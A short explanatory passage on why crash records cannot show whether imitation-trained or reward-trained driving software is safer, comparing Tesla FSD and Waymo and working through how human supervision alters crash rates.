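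We still can't tell from these records whether copying people or training on a reward produces safer driving. Both companies' software learns from human driving, and neither company discloses how much it relies on a reward. Their cars also differ in many other ways that affect safety. FSD mainly uses eight cameras, and owners can use it on most roads. Waymo adds lidar, radar and detailed maps, operates in selected areas, maintains its own fleet, and has remote staff who can advise its cars in unclear situations.

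Human supervision alone could give the less reliable of two systems the lower crash rate. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km, and its driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them, so it crashes once every 10 million km. A driverless system that makes such a mistake every 5 million km, with nobody to correct it, crashes twice as often, although its software is 500 times more reliable.

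A fair comparison would test differently trained planners in the same car, on the same streets, with the same supervision. The road test by Tomov and colleagues came close, but it measured takeovers, not crashes.
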